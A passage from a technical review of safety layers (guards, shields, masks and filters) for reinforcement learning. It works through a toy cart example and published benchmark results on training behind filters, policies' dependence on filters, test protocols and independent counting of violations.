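The penalty should depend on what the learner proposed, which is easier with a shield than with a guard. At (6, 3), a guard takes over before the learner proposes anything. If the run ends when the cart lands on cell 8, a penalty above 1.9 for this takeover makes the six-step route that avoids the guard better than the four-step route. With a shield, the learner can propose braking at (6, 3) and take the four-step route without a penalty.

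### Effects on off-policy and on-policy algorithms

An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose, so it can use either record. But if the program records only executed actions, the algorithm never corrects its estimate for accelerating at (5, 2). The learning target must then leave out forbidden actions, as it does with a mask.

An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, assumes that the recorded actions come from its current policy. Suppose the learner at (5, 2) accelerates, coasts and brakes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield turns acceleration into braking. Suppose also that the learner has not yet learned to speed up again after braking, so braking returns 8.1 and coasting 9. The average return is then 8.37. A policy gradient algorithm raises the probability of actions that do better than average and lowers that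 of the others. On average, the logits receive these updates:

| Logit | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −0.135 | 0 |
| Coast | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Brake | −0.054 | −0.189 |

Most of the braking happens because the learner proposed to accelerate, so acceleration should receive the largest penalty. If the program records the executed action instead of the proposed one, braking receives the whole penalty. The learner then proposes braking less and accelerating more, even though both have the same result under the shield.

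In *FAITH*, PPO learns from the probability of the proposed action and the return that followed under the filter. Gros and colleagues argue that a policy gradient should account for the projection itself, but that Q-learning needs no change if it records proposed actions. Krasowski and colleagues, who cite this argument, consider it unclear whether the correction is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

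### A benchmark of masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three ways of enforcing a limit on two simulated tasks: using a motor to balance a pendulum upright, and keeping a drone that moves only in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three methods used the same control-invariant set. They trained policies using PPO, with both discrete and continuous actions, and three off-policy algorithms: DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), and TD3 and SAC (which handle continuous actions). They ran each combination with ten random seeds.

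None of the protected learners broke the limit. The unprotected ones broke it during training, even after they had converged.

The highest possible reward on the pendulum is 0, and most combinations came close to it. The exceptions were PPO learners whose program recorded executed actions. The table gives the average reward and the share of steps with an intervention under projection, over 30 test episodes.

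| What the program records | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.06, 0% | −0.15, 3% | −0.07, 0% |
| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.07, 0% | −0.14, 0% | −0.08, 0% |
| Executed action | −1.14, 76% | −0.52, 28% | −0.07, 0% |
| Both | −0.07, 0% | −0.09, 0% | −0.07, 0% |

With continuous actions, the safety layer supplied the action in three quarters of this PPO learner's steps. TD3 learned equally well from every kind of record.

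The methods differed more on the drone. When the program recorded proposed actions without a penalty, replacement with a random safe action earned a higher return than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms. It also intervened much less often than projection. Adding a penalty gave both replacement and projection their highest return and fewest interventions, and these learners outperformed the unprotected ones on average. Recording the executed action, either alone or alongside the proposed one, helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the executed action itself.

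They recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only for off-policy algorithms. A constant penalty was enough in their tasks, but other tasks may need tuning. The poor result for masking is weaker evidence about masks in general, because the box-shaped mask they used suits a drone badly. The mask's intervention rate isn't comparable with the others, since they measured it by the size of the allowed set instead of by counting changed actions.

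### Dependence on the safety layer

The networks that learned Snake behind a shield played worse without it, and a policy can depend completely on its safety layer. For example, the cart that always accelerates lands on cell 8 in four steps, the earliest possible time, because a guard or shield brakes at (6, 3). Without a penalty for interventions, this policy earns the highest possible return, so training has nothing left to correct. If an engineer then removes the guard or shield, the cart moves from (6, 3) to (9, 3), misses cell 8 and falls on the fifth step.

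In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues looked for such dependence and also tried to make comparisons in this field fairer. They had reproduced earlier work from its original code and found that some comparisons favoured the safe methods, for instance by giving only the unprotected learners a wider range of starting states. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences.

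They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, with PPO and SAC. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit was about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres and fell as it approached.

There were five training configurations:

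- no filter
- no filter, with a penalty for violations
- a filter, with the proposed action recorded
- a filter, with the proposed action recorded and a penalty for interventions
- a filter, with the executed action recorded

In the docking tasks, Hamilton and colleagues combined explicit and implicit safe sets with two kinds of response. One was a simplex filter, which works like the Simplex architecture, and the other was an active set-invariance filter (ASIF), which projects unsafe commands. They tested the finished policies with the filter on and off. For PPO agents in two-dimensional docking that recorded proposed actions, the results were:

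| Filter in training | Docked, no penalty: on / off | Docked, with penalty: on / off | Steps over the speed limit, with penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 1.2 |
| Explicit ASIF | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 152.8 |
| Implicit simplex | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 147.6 |
| Implicit ASIF | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 156.4 |

Agents trained without a penalty docked far less often once the filter was off, for three of the four filters. Agents trained with a penalty had a smaller drop but still exceeded the speed limit on about 150 steps per run. On the pendulum, the same PPO configurations did equally well with and without the filter. Dependence on the filter also varied between random seeds, so one good training run does not rule it out.

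To find out how training with a filter affected a policy, an engineer needs agents trained without one for comparison. Performance can drop when the filter is turned off even if the agent never trained with it. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for violations docked in 73 percent of runs with the implicit simplex filter on and in 27 percent with it off. Their training had given them no reason to obey the speed limit, and the filter slowed them down in time to dock. Agents trained with the penalty but no filter docked in 91 percent of runs with that filter on and in 93 percent with it off.

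### Filter type, penalty size and algorithm

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit simplex filter is the best filter to train with. They argue that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the learner more room to explore, whereas an ASIF makes many small corrections near the limit and produces more repetitive data.

Their tables suggest another explanation, the size of the penalty. The agent lost 0.001 in reward for each step with an intervention, but at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. Agents trained behind the explicit simplex filter without an intervention penalty had an average test return of −22.5 with the filter on, and 242 interventions per run. That is close to −0.1 per intervention, so the filter apparently held the craft very slightly above the speed limit. If agents trained with an intervention penalty were also penalized for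 speeding, as the list of rewards indicates, they lost about a hundred times as much by relying on this filter as they would have from the intervention penalty alone. Behind the other three filters, agents could rely on the filter without the speeding penalty, and those trained with an intervention penalty had positive returns despite 108 to 205 interventions per run. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

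PPO agents did badly when the executed action was recorded for training. In two-dimensional docking, they docked in at most 2.3 percent of runs. On the pendulum, where the maximum return is 1,000, they scored 851 with the filter and 307 without it. Without the filter, they lost the pendulum after an average of 65 of 200 steps. SAC agents that recorded executed actions scored 985 with or without the filter. These results agree with those of Krasowski and colleagues for PPO and TD3.

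The evidence is weaker for the broader conclusion that on-policy algorithms benefit more from a filter. In two-dimensional docking, SAC succeeded at most 5.8 percent of the time in any configuration, with or without a filter. The designers of the docking environments had chosen the reward values for PPO, which may explain much of SAC's low success rate. Both algorithms solved the pendulum task without a filter.

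Training without a filter but with a penalty for violations was the most consistent configuration, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more than safe exploration. That is useful advice for an engineer who can train in a simulator. Because this configuration breaks the limit during training, they recommend a filter with an intervention penalty for training on a real machine. Training with that penalty behind the explicit simplex filter also did better in two-dimensional docking, with 89 percent success when tested without the filter, compared with 68 percent.

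### A filter removed from training

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that removed the filter from a learner that chose each command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save communication and computing, but the machine runs uncorrected between updates. The filter predicts the state at the next update. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a conventional controller gives the command instead and holds it for the shortest interval, and the learner receives a penalty of 100.

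They trained policies with and without the filter and its penalty. The table shows the average interval between commands, over three seeds.

| System | With filter and penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The policies trained without the filter gave more commands but controlled the cart and the drone less well. Their measured deviation from the target position was twice as large for the cart and three times as large for the drone. Haroon and colleagues removed the filter and the penalty together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

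Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the filter's effect. It let the learner's commands through unfiltered but kept a penalty, adjusted automatically during training, based on the same prediction. Intervals were 21 to 52 percent shorter than with the filter, and up to 35 percent of the drone's steps were violations. The filter's advantage disappeared for a drone moving in three dimensions and trained with SAC, where the penalty alone produced no violations and slightly longer intervals (0.31 seconds, compared with 0.302 with the filter).

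PPO did poorly in this study. Its best interval on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for DQN. Haroon and colleagues suggest that an off-policy algorithm makes better use of rare, large penalties because it can replay them. Together, this study and Hamilton and colleagues' results give no general reason to prefer on-policy algorithms behind a filter.

### The best attainable return

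*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit what a fully trained policy can achieve. The paper calls a filter perfect if it allows every action that is certain to keep the machine in the largest control-invariant set, and replaces every other action with one that does. None of the experiments above shows whether a filter limits a fully trained policy.

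Behind a perfect filter, the machine executes only safe actions, so no policy can earn more than the best policy that never breaks the limit. The filter never changes that policy's actions, so the policy earns the same return with or without it. The maximum return behind the filter therefore equals the maximum return among safe policies. Alshiekh and colleagues had shown that learning converges to the best policy their shield permits, and this result adds that a perfect filter permits the best safe policy.

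The theorem assumes that training starts inside the control-invariant set, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and that the filter stays on after training. It shows that filtering does not reduce the performance of the policy and filter together, so the policy may still depend completely on the filter. For example, the cart that always accelerates earns the same return behind the shield as the best safe policy.

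The theorem also compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which may have a lower return than the best unrestricted policy. If falls carry no penalty, for example, accelerating at (5, 2) returns 10, while the best safe action returns 9. Any mechanism that enforces the safety limit gives up this difference.

A filter that is stricter than necessary lowers the best return. Suppose an engineer keeps cell 9 free as a margin. The safety layer must then keep the cart out of (6, 3), so landing on cell 8 takes five steps from the start instead of four, and the best return falls from 7.29 to 6.56. A guard has a similar effect in states such as (4, 1), from which the cart takes one step longer to land than under the shield.

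Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot with more than 40 observed quantities. One task was to reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls, and the other was to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. The other simulated a recovery after each proposed action and required it to end with the robot stopped. All but one comparison method used SAC, and every method ran with five seeds.

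The simulation-based filter prevented all violations in both tasks. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Final returns with either filter were at least as high as without one, and clearly higher with the simulation-based filter on the circle task. A filter cannot make a better safe policy available, so that gain must come from more successful learning.

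### Faster and slower learning

Oh and colleagues attribute the gain on the circle task to its reward, which encourages the robot to drive fast near a wall. Without a filter, the learner often hits the wall while exploring, and each collision ends the run. The filter prevents these collisions, so more of the data come from useful driving. In the other task, the direct route to the goal is often clear of obstacles, and the filter sped up learning much less.

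The cart shows the same effect. A learner that begins at the start cell and picks each of the three actions with equal probability lands on cell 8 in only 55 percent of runs. In the others, it rolls past and eventually falls. With the shield, it always lands on cell 8 eventually, because skipping that cell would mean reaching cell 9 or beyond at speed 2 or 3, and the shield blocks every such move. The shield uses no information about the goal, but in this example the dangerous actions are also the ones that miss it.

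Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that protected learners converged at least as fast as unprotected ones and received more reward early in training. They attribute the speed partly to the learners having fewer actions to explore.

A safety layer slows learning when it blocks experience the learner needs. SAC gives extra value to actions it has rarely tried, but near a limit the filter stops it from ever trying some of them. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit simplex filter, SAC agents did not improve during training unless they received a penalty for interventions. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the learner has difficulty recognising the pattern without some sign that the filter has intervened.

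A program can use a model to supply the missing experience. Hamilton and colleagues describe a method for this, based on Phan and colleagues' rover work, but did not test it. When the filter replaces an action, the program records the executed step and adds an estimate of what the proposed action would have done. So far this works only with off-policy algorithms, and the estimate must look far enough ahead to include any failure the action leads to. For accelerating at (5, 2), a model that simulates one step predicts that the cart will reach (8, 3), landing on cell 8 and earning a reward of 10, but it misses the fall one step later. Unless the program marks (8, 3) as lost or simulates the next step too, the learner will learn from the added record that accelerating is the best action, even though it leads to the fall.

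## Choosing, combining and testing safety layers

The choice of safety layer depends mostly on what the engineer knows about the machine. The table compares four kinds of layer. Its counts are for the cart on a dry track, where the cart can still stop from 36 states, which gives 108 state-action pairs.

| Layer | What it needs | What it guarantees | Freedom it leaves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
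| Guard | A safety condition, a recovery action and a bound on the learner's steps | The limit holds for any learner, if the recovery works wherever it takes over | Every action or none (72 pairs) | The condition fails too late, or the recovery leaves the machine stuck |
| Synthesized shield | A formal limit and a conservative model | The limit, or a bound on the risk, holds for everything the model allows | Every action the model shows to be safe (90 pairs) | The machine does something the model leaves out |
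| Hand-written mask | A rule that lists the forbidden actions in each state | Nothing, until someone proves the rule correct | Depends on the rule (101 pairs if it forbids only immediate falls) | It lets the machine reach a state with no safe action |
| Learned mask | Recorded transitions, including dangerous ones | Nothing, though tests can measure its errors | Depends on the data | The network approves a fatal action |

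A less restrictive mask is not always better. Of the 101 pairs that the simple mask allows, 11 lead to states from which the cart cannot avoid a fall. Krasowski and colleagues note that Huang and Ontañón's analysis of masks assumes the designer already knows which actions are safe, which is typically true only in games and grid worlds.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a method that guarantees a bound on risk for a machine that behaves randomly, both during training and afterwards. The guarantee holds if the engineer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

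### A decision procedure

Four questions narrow the choice.

1. Does the limit depend on history? If it does, add the relevant history to the state, such as the number of seconds since a valve last changed its setting. Without it, no layer can tell whether an action is safe.
2. Is there a recovery action that the engineer trusts? If there is, build a guard first, because it works with any learner and gives other layers something to fall back on. If there isn't, as with an insulin pump, the layer has to check each action before the machine carries it out.
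3. Is there a model that covers everything the machine might do? If it is small enough, compute a shield from it. If it is too large, simulate the recovery after each proposed action instead. Without a model, keep the guard and use a learned mask only as an aid to training. Without a model or a trusted recovery, none of these layers can enforce the limit, and the learner should not control the real machine.
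4. Are the actions discrete? If there are only a few, use the shield's list as a mask. If the actions are continuous, start by replacing unsafe ones with the recovery action.

How large a model can be depends on the method. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, an exact way to compute safe sets for continuous systems, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. Set-based methods, which track whole regions of states at once, scale much better but can represent only regions of certain shapes.

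For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection only to engineers who already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller. They found replacement the easiest method to implement. Engineers could avoid choosing between the two by dividing a robot's commands into a few discrete options, but Kim, Corsi and colleagues consider it essential to specify safety for real robots over continuous states and actions (*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

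The cart's limit doesn't depend on history, braking is a trusted recovery, the model is exact and small, and there are three actions. The engineer can therefore use a mask computed from the shield and keep a guard in case something goes wrong.

### A guard above a shielded learner

The tree for this combination is

Sequence(Fallback(safe?, recover), shielded learner)

The safety lemma of Sprague and Ögren covers any learner whose steps are short enough, including one behind a shield. Choosing the condition "safe?" is the difficult part.

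The guard's usual condition lets the learner drive only in the 24 states where every action is safe. The shield has nothing to block in those states, so the cart has no more freedom than under the guard alone. If the guard checks only that the cart is in one of the 36 states, the learner can use all 90 pairs, but the guard can't make up for a faulty shield. For example, if the shield wrongly allows acceleration at (5, 2), the guard doesn't start braking until (8, 3), which is too late.

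Tightening the shield so that it never triggers the stricter guard doesn't help either. The shield would have to confine the cart to 22 states, none of which has the cart moving on cell 8, so the cart could never land there. On this track, the engineer has to choose between the full freedom the shield allows and a guard that covers every possible fault in the shield.

A compromise is to let the guard act on faults it can detect in time, such as a mismatch between the model and the machine. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that pairs a mask with a second monitor, which checks recent transitions against the model. Suppose the cart coasts from (3, 2) to (6, 2) instead of (5, 2). The track must be slippery, so the dry-track shield no longer applies. The guard can take over at once, and braking from (6, 2) stops the cart in time even if it slides again.

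### When the shield finds no safe action

Shields differ in what they do when no action passes their test. The post-posed shield in the library by Pranger and Könighofer calls a function that the engineer supplies, which may return a fixed action such as braking. That function is a natural place for a guard's recovery. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield works only inside the set of states that its data support, and the program ends or resets the run when the machine leaves that set. Resetting works in a simulator, but a real machine needs a controller to take over.

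With a preemptive shield, the guard can ask for the list of allowed actions before the learner runs:

Sequence(Fallback(Sequence(safe?, action left?), recover), shielded learner)

If the list is empty, "action left?" fails and the recovery starts. A post-posed shield may detect the problem only after the learner has chosen an action. In that case the shielded learner should return Failure, and a Fallback(shielded learner, recover) can run the recovery in the same tick, so that the machine is never without a command.

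Whether the recovery succeeds depends on why the list was empty. If a coarse grid or a rounding error made the shield reject safe actions, braking may well work. At (9, 3), where every action leads to a fall, the recovery can at best reduce the damage.

### A guard that checks the proposed action

A behavior tree can also enforce the limit action by action. The nodes need a shared memory, which programmers call a blackboard:

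Sequence(propose, Fallback(proposal safe?, replace), execute)

On each tick, "propose" runs the learner's network, writes the chosen action to the blackboard and returns Success. The condition "proposal safe?" calculates the next state and checks whether it is one of the 36. If it isn't, "replace" overwrites the action with braking and returns Success. Finally, "execute" sends the stored action to the motors and returns Running.

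At (5, 2), coasting would lead to (7, 2), so a proposal to coast passes. Accelerating would lead to (8, 3), so the cart brakes instead. The tree allows the same 90 pairs as the shield and behaves exactly like a post-posed shield that replaces unsafe actions with braking. It also depends on the same assumptions about the model and the sensors.

The guarantee therefore depends mainly on which set of states the test uses, whether the test takes the proposed action as input and whether the replacement is safe. If the test checked only that the next cell is on the track, the cart could fall whether the test was in a tree or in a shield. The tree also requires that only "execute" command the motors and that the Sequence be reactive. A non-reactive Sequence would keep sending an old action without checking a new one.

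### Acting on an old observation

So far the safety layer has always received the cart's current state. Suppose instead that each observation is one step old. When the cart is at (6, 3), the guard receives (3, 2), a state in which the learner is allowed to drive. If the learner accelerates, the cart reaches (9, 3), and the guard starts braking one step too late.

One remedy is to widen the guard's margin to cover the case where the learner accelerated after the observation and accelerates again now. This is also the worst case for a guard that runs only on every second step, so the guard again lets the learner drive in only 10 states. Depending on the speed, the guard acts three to five cells earlier than it would with a current observation.

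A better remedy is for the guard to store the last command the cart executed. If the guard receives (3, 2) and the stored command shows that the cart has accelerated since, it can calculate that the cart is now at (6, 3). On a dry track, this completely restores the original guard.

The table shows what happens to a learner that always accelerates, with one run from a standstill on each of cells 0 to 7.

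| Safety layer | Falls | Stuck before cell 8 | Lands on cell 8 and stays on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard, current observation | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Guard, old observation treated as current | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard, old observation, wider margin | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Guard, old observation and last command | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The last observation and the commands issued since then are not enough to determine the current state when something unpredictable can happen between the observation and the action. On the slippery track, a cart last seen at (2, 2) that has coasted since is now at (4, 2) or (5, 2). Coasting again is safe from (4, 2) but not from (5, 2). Because the shield cannot distinguish the two states, it has to forbid coasting in both, and so it acts one cell earlier than it would with a current observation.

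In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for machines that observe their state δ steps late. The shield stores the last δ actions and allows a new one only if it is safe in every state the machine could have reached by now. The algorithm first solves the game without delay and deletes the losing states, then repeats this for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. It can delete these states because a state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one. This avoids treating each combination of a state and stored actions as a new state, which would make the game grow exponentially with the delay.

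In a driving simulator with half-second time steps, a longer delay made the shield brake earlier when a car approached a pedestrian, because the pedestrian might have moved closer since the last observation. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

Delay reduced task performance more clearly in a grid world where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. Without delay, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened 90.9 times. With a three-step delay, the robot collected 26.8, and the shield intervened 122 times.

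In the pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally had no safe action left because its model rounded distances and speeds. This led to no violations, but a guard would have given the car a defined response in those cases.

### A test protocol

A test should run the same policy from the same starting states with the safety layer on and off. The runs without the layer should take place in a simulator. The difference in violations shows what the layer prevented. The number of interventions is not a substitute, because many blocked actions would have done no harm.

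Testing the policy without the safety layer also shows whether it depends on the layer, and published results disagree on how likely that is. Policies that Könighofer and colleagues trained behind an online shield did worse once the shield was off, even if it had blocked only actions with less than a 50 percent chance of staying safe. In contrast, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that their agents stayed safe after initial training behind a shield, so the researchers could eventually switch it off.

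A high reward doesn't show that an agent is safe, so violations have to be counted separately. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a slippery grid next to lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

The log should keep violations and interventions in separate columns, and a violation should stay on record even if the run later succeeds. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to rewards. The learner receives a further penalty, proportional to the size of the violation, for each step on which it violates a safety property again.

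The results also need a separate column for stuck runs. The guard with the wider margin never lets the cart fall, but it leaves half of the runs stuck before cell 8. If a test counted only violations, this guard would score as well as the one that remembers the last command.

The starting states should include those close to the boundary of the safe set. On the cart's track, braking is the only safe action in six states: (9, 1), (7, 2), (8, 2), (4, 3), (5, 3) and (6, 3). Any other action in these states makes a fall unavoidable, but a well-trained policy that starts from cell 0 may visit only one or two of them. It also helps to start a few runs in the four states from which no action can save the cart, to check that the layer raises an alarm.

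A learner with a good policy rarely proposes a dangerous action, so even thousands of runs may barely test the safety layer. An engineer should also test the layer with a learner that acts at random and one that always picks the most dangerous action. The cart's model is small enough that a program can check all 108 pairs of state and action and prove that the layer keeps the cart within the 36 states with any learner.

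### How much a clean record proves

Larger machines require sampling, and some risk remains even if no sampled run has a violation. If each run has a probability q of a violation, the probability that n independent runs have none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate, about 3/n.

| Independent runs | Violations | Highest rate at 95% confidence |
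|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |

A rate of 0.3 percent may still be too high, because a robot that completes 100 runs a day would break its limit about twice a week.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. The cart and its learner in the delay test are deterministic, so a thousand runs from cell 0 would all be identical. Steps within a run depend on one another, so 1,000 runs of 100 steps do not count as 100,000 trials. If all the runs use one trained policy, the result applies only to that policy. It also applies only to the mix of starting states in the test, so the rate for runs that start near the boundary should be calculated separately.

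### Counting violations independently

These statistics are only as good as the count of violations. Suppose the cart's position sensor always reads one cell too low, and a cart standing on cell 1 has a learner that always accelerates. The guard sees

(0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 2), (6, 3), (8, 2), (9, 1), (9, 0),

which is exactly the safe run from the introduction. The cart's real positions are 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so it has fallen off the track. If the guard keeps the log, the log shows no violation.

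A layer can also miss a violation because it has no rule against it, as *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. This system for robots in chemistry laboratories uses a language model to translate written safety rules into monitors that check each action before the robot carries it out. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, so the monitor blocks any pour that would combine them.

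In one experiment, a learned controller ran with a safety layer on 14 tasks in a simulated laboratory. The layer changed less than 0.5 percent of the actions and logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per run. These counts come from the layer itself, and there is no corresponding figure for the controller without it, so the results don't show whether the layer reduced violations on these tasks.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of which were unsafe. Sixteen of the unsafe ones involved hazards for which the system had no type of monitor, such as heat from a chemical reaction. Every version of the system missed all 16, including one built from the human annotators' translations of the rules. The test revealed these misses only because the scenarios were labeled, and a log kept by the same monitors during a live run would not have shown them.

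The paper's headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. The first figure comes from runs with monitors from a basic version of the translation model and the second from runs with monitors from the finished version, so both runs had a safety layer. The active layer also logged the unsafe events, so different monitors probably counted them for each figure.

One experiment does compare runs with and without the safety layer, using a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behavior. With the layer, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and it intervened on 3.2 percent of steps. The main text calls the checker independent of the layer, but according to the appendix, it replays each run through the layer's own compiled monitors. Using the same checker for both conditions makes their violation counts comparable, but the checker can't detect hazards that the monitors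 don't cover.

An independent counter should check the original limit against the simulator's true state or, on a real machine, against a separate sensor. It should not reuse the safety layer's rules, model or state estimate. In LabGuard, the safety layer also records what each container holds, so an independent counter would need its own record of the chemicals.
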